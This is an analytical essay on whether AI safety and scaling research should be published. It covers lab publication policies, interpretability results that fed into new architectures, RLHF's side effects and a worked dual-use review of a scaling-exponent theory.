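The scaling papers of 2020 and 2022 were open by later standards. Kaplan's group at OpenAI published its exponents and its advice on model size, and Hoffmann's group at DeepMind then published a way to get a better model from the same compute, which any competitor could use. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. It included a graph of how well smaller runs had predicted GPT-4's loss, but the graph's scale hid how much compute the runs had used.

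According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, when they started turning their research into products. The rules are mostly internal, so outsiders depend on leaks and on what employees are willing to say. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collected such accounts from three companies. These accounts are the best available guide to practice in 2026, though the rules may have changed since 2025.

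Google DeepMind had the most specific restrictions. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that it held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Chinchilla's recipe would be an obvious candidate for such a delay today.

Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how much of its safety work gets published. One former employee wrote in 2025 that most of it was unpublished. A current researcher said that most of the company's work on catastrophic risks was published, but added that others might feel more pressure than he did. A former policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution.

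Anthropic seems to decide case by case what to publish. A senior employee said in 2023 that the company would publish safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish, and that the main obstacle was the time it took.

A laboratory can leave a result unpublished because it is dangerous, because it would help a competitor, or because nobody had time to write it up. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies. For a result about scaling, the first two reasons are nearly the same, since anything that would speed up AI development in general would also help competitors.

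### How much safety research has leaked into capabilities

The architectures H3 and Hyena are the clearest documented case of interpretability research influencing new model designs. Both build on state-space models, which were worse than attention at finding a particular item in what they had read. In associative recall, a standard test of this ability, a model reads pairs such as "a 3, b 7, c 1", then sees "b" and has to answer "7". Anthropic's research on induction heads had shown how a transformer with two attention layers can do something very similar. The first layer records, at each token, which token came before it, and the second uses those records to find the earlier match and copy what followed.

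*Interpretability externalities case study* documents that the H3 paper includes a sketch of such a two-layer model, based on Anthropic's construction. Hyena's designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without several inspirations, including this research.

An acknowledgement shows that the research influenced the new designs, but not how much later they would have appeared without it. Researchers had used associative recall to test neural networks since at least 2014, so H3's designers might have found the same weakness on their own. The case study concluded in 2023 that the two papers would probably do little to bring advanced AI closer. But later that year, researchers published Mamba, a more successful architecture that reuses part of H3's design, and developers have since combined Mamba layers with attention in large language models such as Jamba. The induction-head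 research is only one of many influences on these models, and nobody has measured how much it contributed.

A much larger case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers, Irving among them, developed it as an alignment method. It also sped up AI, mainly by making language models pleasant and useful enough to sell as chatbots, which brought in money for further capabilities research. A reviewer who asked only whether RLHF lowered a model's loss would have missed this effect. *On closed-door AI safety research* treats RLHF as hard to classify even in hindsight, because such indirect effects are so difficult to estimate.

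In 2023 H3 helped start a debate over whether interpretability researchers should keep publishing. One participant admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment and capabilities are easier to improve. This participant preferred invitation-only workshops. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* saw no reason for special caution about the whole field. The commenter argued that researchers in any field should hold back a result if they have a specific reason to expect harm, as physicists did with some findings that could help build an atomic bomb.

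The second position is easier to defend for interpretability than for scaling theory. Most interpretability results describe one mechanism in one model and don't suggest how to improve it. A theory that explains what limits the scaling exponent also shows what a developer would have to change, so there will often be a specific reason for concern from the start.

Safety researchers can also overestimate the safety benefit of publishing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of many language models a single capability score based on standard tests, then compared it with the model's scores on safety tests. Several safety scores rose closely with general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Other scores, including some measures of bias, had little relation to capability, and more capable models scored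 as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

A method that steepened the scaling curve would probably also raise TruthfulQA scores, and its inventors could present this as progress in safety. A reviewer should compare models of equal general ability and count only the improvement that remains.

### Attackers and defenders

Computer security has an older version of the publication problem. If someone publishes a flaw in a program, attackers can exploit it, but the developer can also fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, how well they can apply it, and whether defenders can find and spread a solution. Disclosure often works well for software because a patch can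 remove the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same of AI, since some kinds of misuse have no easy fix.

A better scaling exponent doesn't fit this framework well. The most likely users are ordinary companies trying to build better products, not attackers, and the danger is that all their models become more capable before anyone can align them. These companies also employ many of the people who would have to defend against that danger, and those people would have nothing to patch. A researcher can give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but 90 days' notice of a steeper scaling curve makes nobody safer unless alignment advances in the meantime.

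It still helps to ask whether others would find the result anyway. That may even be easier to answer for scaling theory than for software flaws, because researchers can see from recent papers how close other groups are.

### The case against secrecy

Publishing results lets outsiders correct them. The fitting error in the Chinchilla formula lasted two years in one of the best-known papers in the field, and Besiroglu's group could find it only because Hoffmann's group had published a plot of their data. In an internal document, the error might have lasted much longer. Outside readers also found the errors in Li's study of factual knowledge because they could inspect its questions and code. An error in a secret theory of alignment would be more dangerous, since a developer might rely on the theory when deciding whether a model was safe to train.

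Secrecy also wastes effort. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that if laboratories don't share results, each one needs its own team for every safety problem. Outside researchers have to guess what the laboratories are doing, so they may repeat finished work or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a laboratory has solved it.

The worst outcome is that one company releases a dangerous model when another already knows how to make it safer. But a company may keep safety research secret to gain a reputation as the only safe one, to get a head start when regulation tightens, or to avoid criticism for not using a method it finds too expensive. There is some evidence of such behaviour among makers of self-driving cars. In interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025, people in that industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and a reason not to share crash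 data.

AI companies use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to try to share some of this information without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. It is unclear how binding the agreement is, and the public description doesn't mention sharing methods for making models safer.

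Secrecy may also fail to keep knowledge from the people it is meant to exclude. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. This may help laboratories near one another, but a theorist in Melbourne or Trieste is less likely to hear about them. If a laboratory has already found a scaling result privately, a safety group that withholds the same result keeps it mainly from academics and other safety groups.

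These arguments are strongest for safety methods and for theories that other people need to check. They are weak for a tested technique that trains models faster and has no safety use, because developers can check it themselves and safety researchers gain almost nothing from its release.

### Reviewing one result

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts a language model's data exponent from two statistics of its training text. In a dual-use review of the theory, a reviewer could ask whether developers could use it to improve their models, who would be able to use it, how soon others would discover it, and how it would benefit safety.

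The paper gives no method for raising the exponent, but it comes close by indicating that a better architecture would have to learn long-range structure from less data. It also describes how to measure whether a network is limited by the length of its context or by how well it uses that context, and a developer could use that test to compare new designs. The gain could be large, because the upper limit on the exponent that follows from Dębowski's theorem is well above the exponents measured in the paper.

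Almost anyone with a modest budget could build on this result, because the code is public and the experiments were small enough for a university to run, though only the large laboratories could test a new architecture at the scale of commercial models.

Other groups would probably have found something similar soon. In 2016, other researchers measured how entropy falls with context length, and in 2024 two members of the group published the idea of a growing context horizon, using artificial languages. Dębowski derived a data exponent from related statistics in December 2025, and Barkeshli's group published its own study of how exponents depend on text a month later. Delaying publication might have gained a year or two at most, and possibly much less.

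The theory has a real but so far small benefit for safety. Researchers might use it to forecast when a model will begin to learn patterns that span long passages. But the tests covered only a few tens of tokens, and nobody has connected the length of the patterns a model can learn to a dangerous ability such as deception.

Publishing the theory seems reasonable on balance. It gives only a vague idea of how to improve capabilities, other groups were close to the same result, and outside researchers need the details to test it against Liu and Gore's theory. Removing the remark about a possible class of better architectures would have achieved little, because an expert could infer that possibility from the formula. A reviewer who thought progress in capabilities was about to stall for lack of theory might reasonably decide against publishing.

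The organizations' policies would probably have led to different decisions:

| Policy | Probable decision |
|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Keep it internal unless someone identifies a specific safety benefit |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Start the project as secret, and publish only if the whole team and most outside advisers agree |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Wait six months if managers consider it strategic |
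| Resolution, 2026 | Publish unless the dual-use review finds a problem |

None of these policies applied to Cagnetta and colleagues, who work at universities and don't present their paper as safety research. In their impact statement, they mention "many potential societal consequences" but don't discuss any. The conference offers authors this standard wording, so readers can't tell from it whether they thought about the effect on capabilities. Much of scaling theory comes from researchers who aren't covered by such policies, which limits what safety organizations can achieve by restricting only their own work.

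The decision would be harder if a safety group used the theory to find an architecture with a larger scaling exponent. Developers could use the design immediately and would benefit more at larger scales, while alignment research would gain little. The group would have good reason to withhold the design, but others could use the published theory to search for it themselves.
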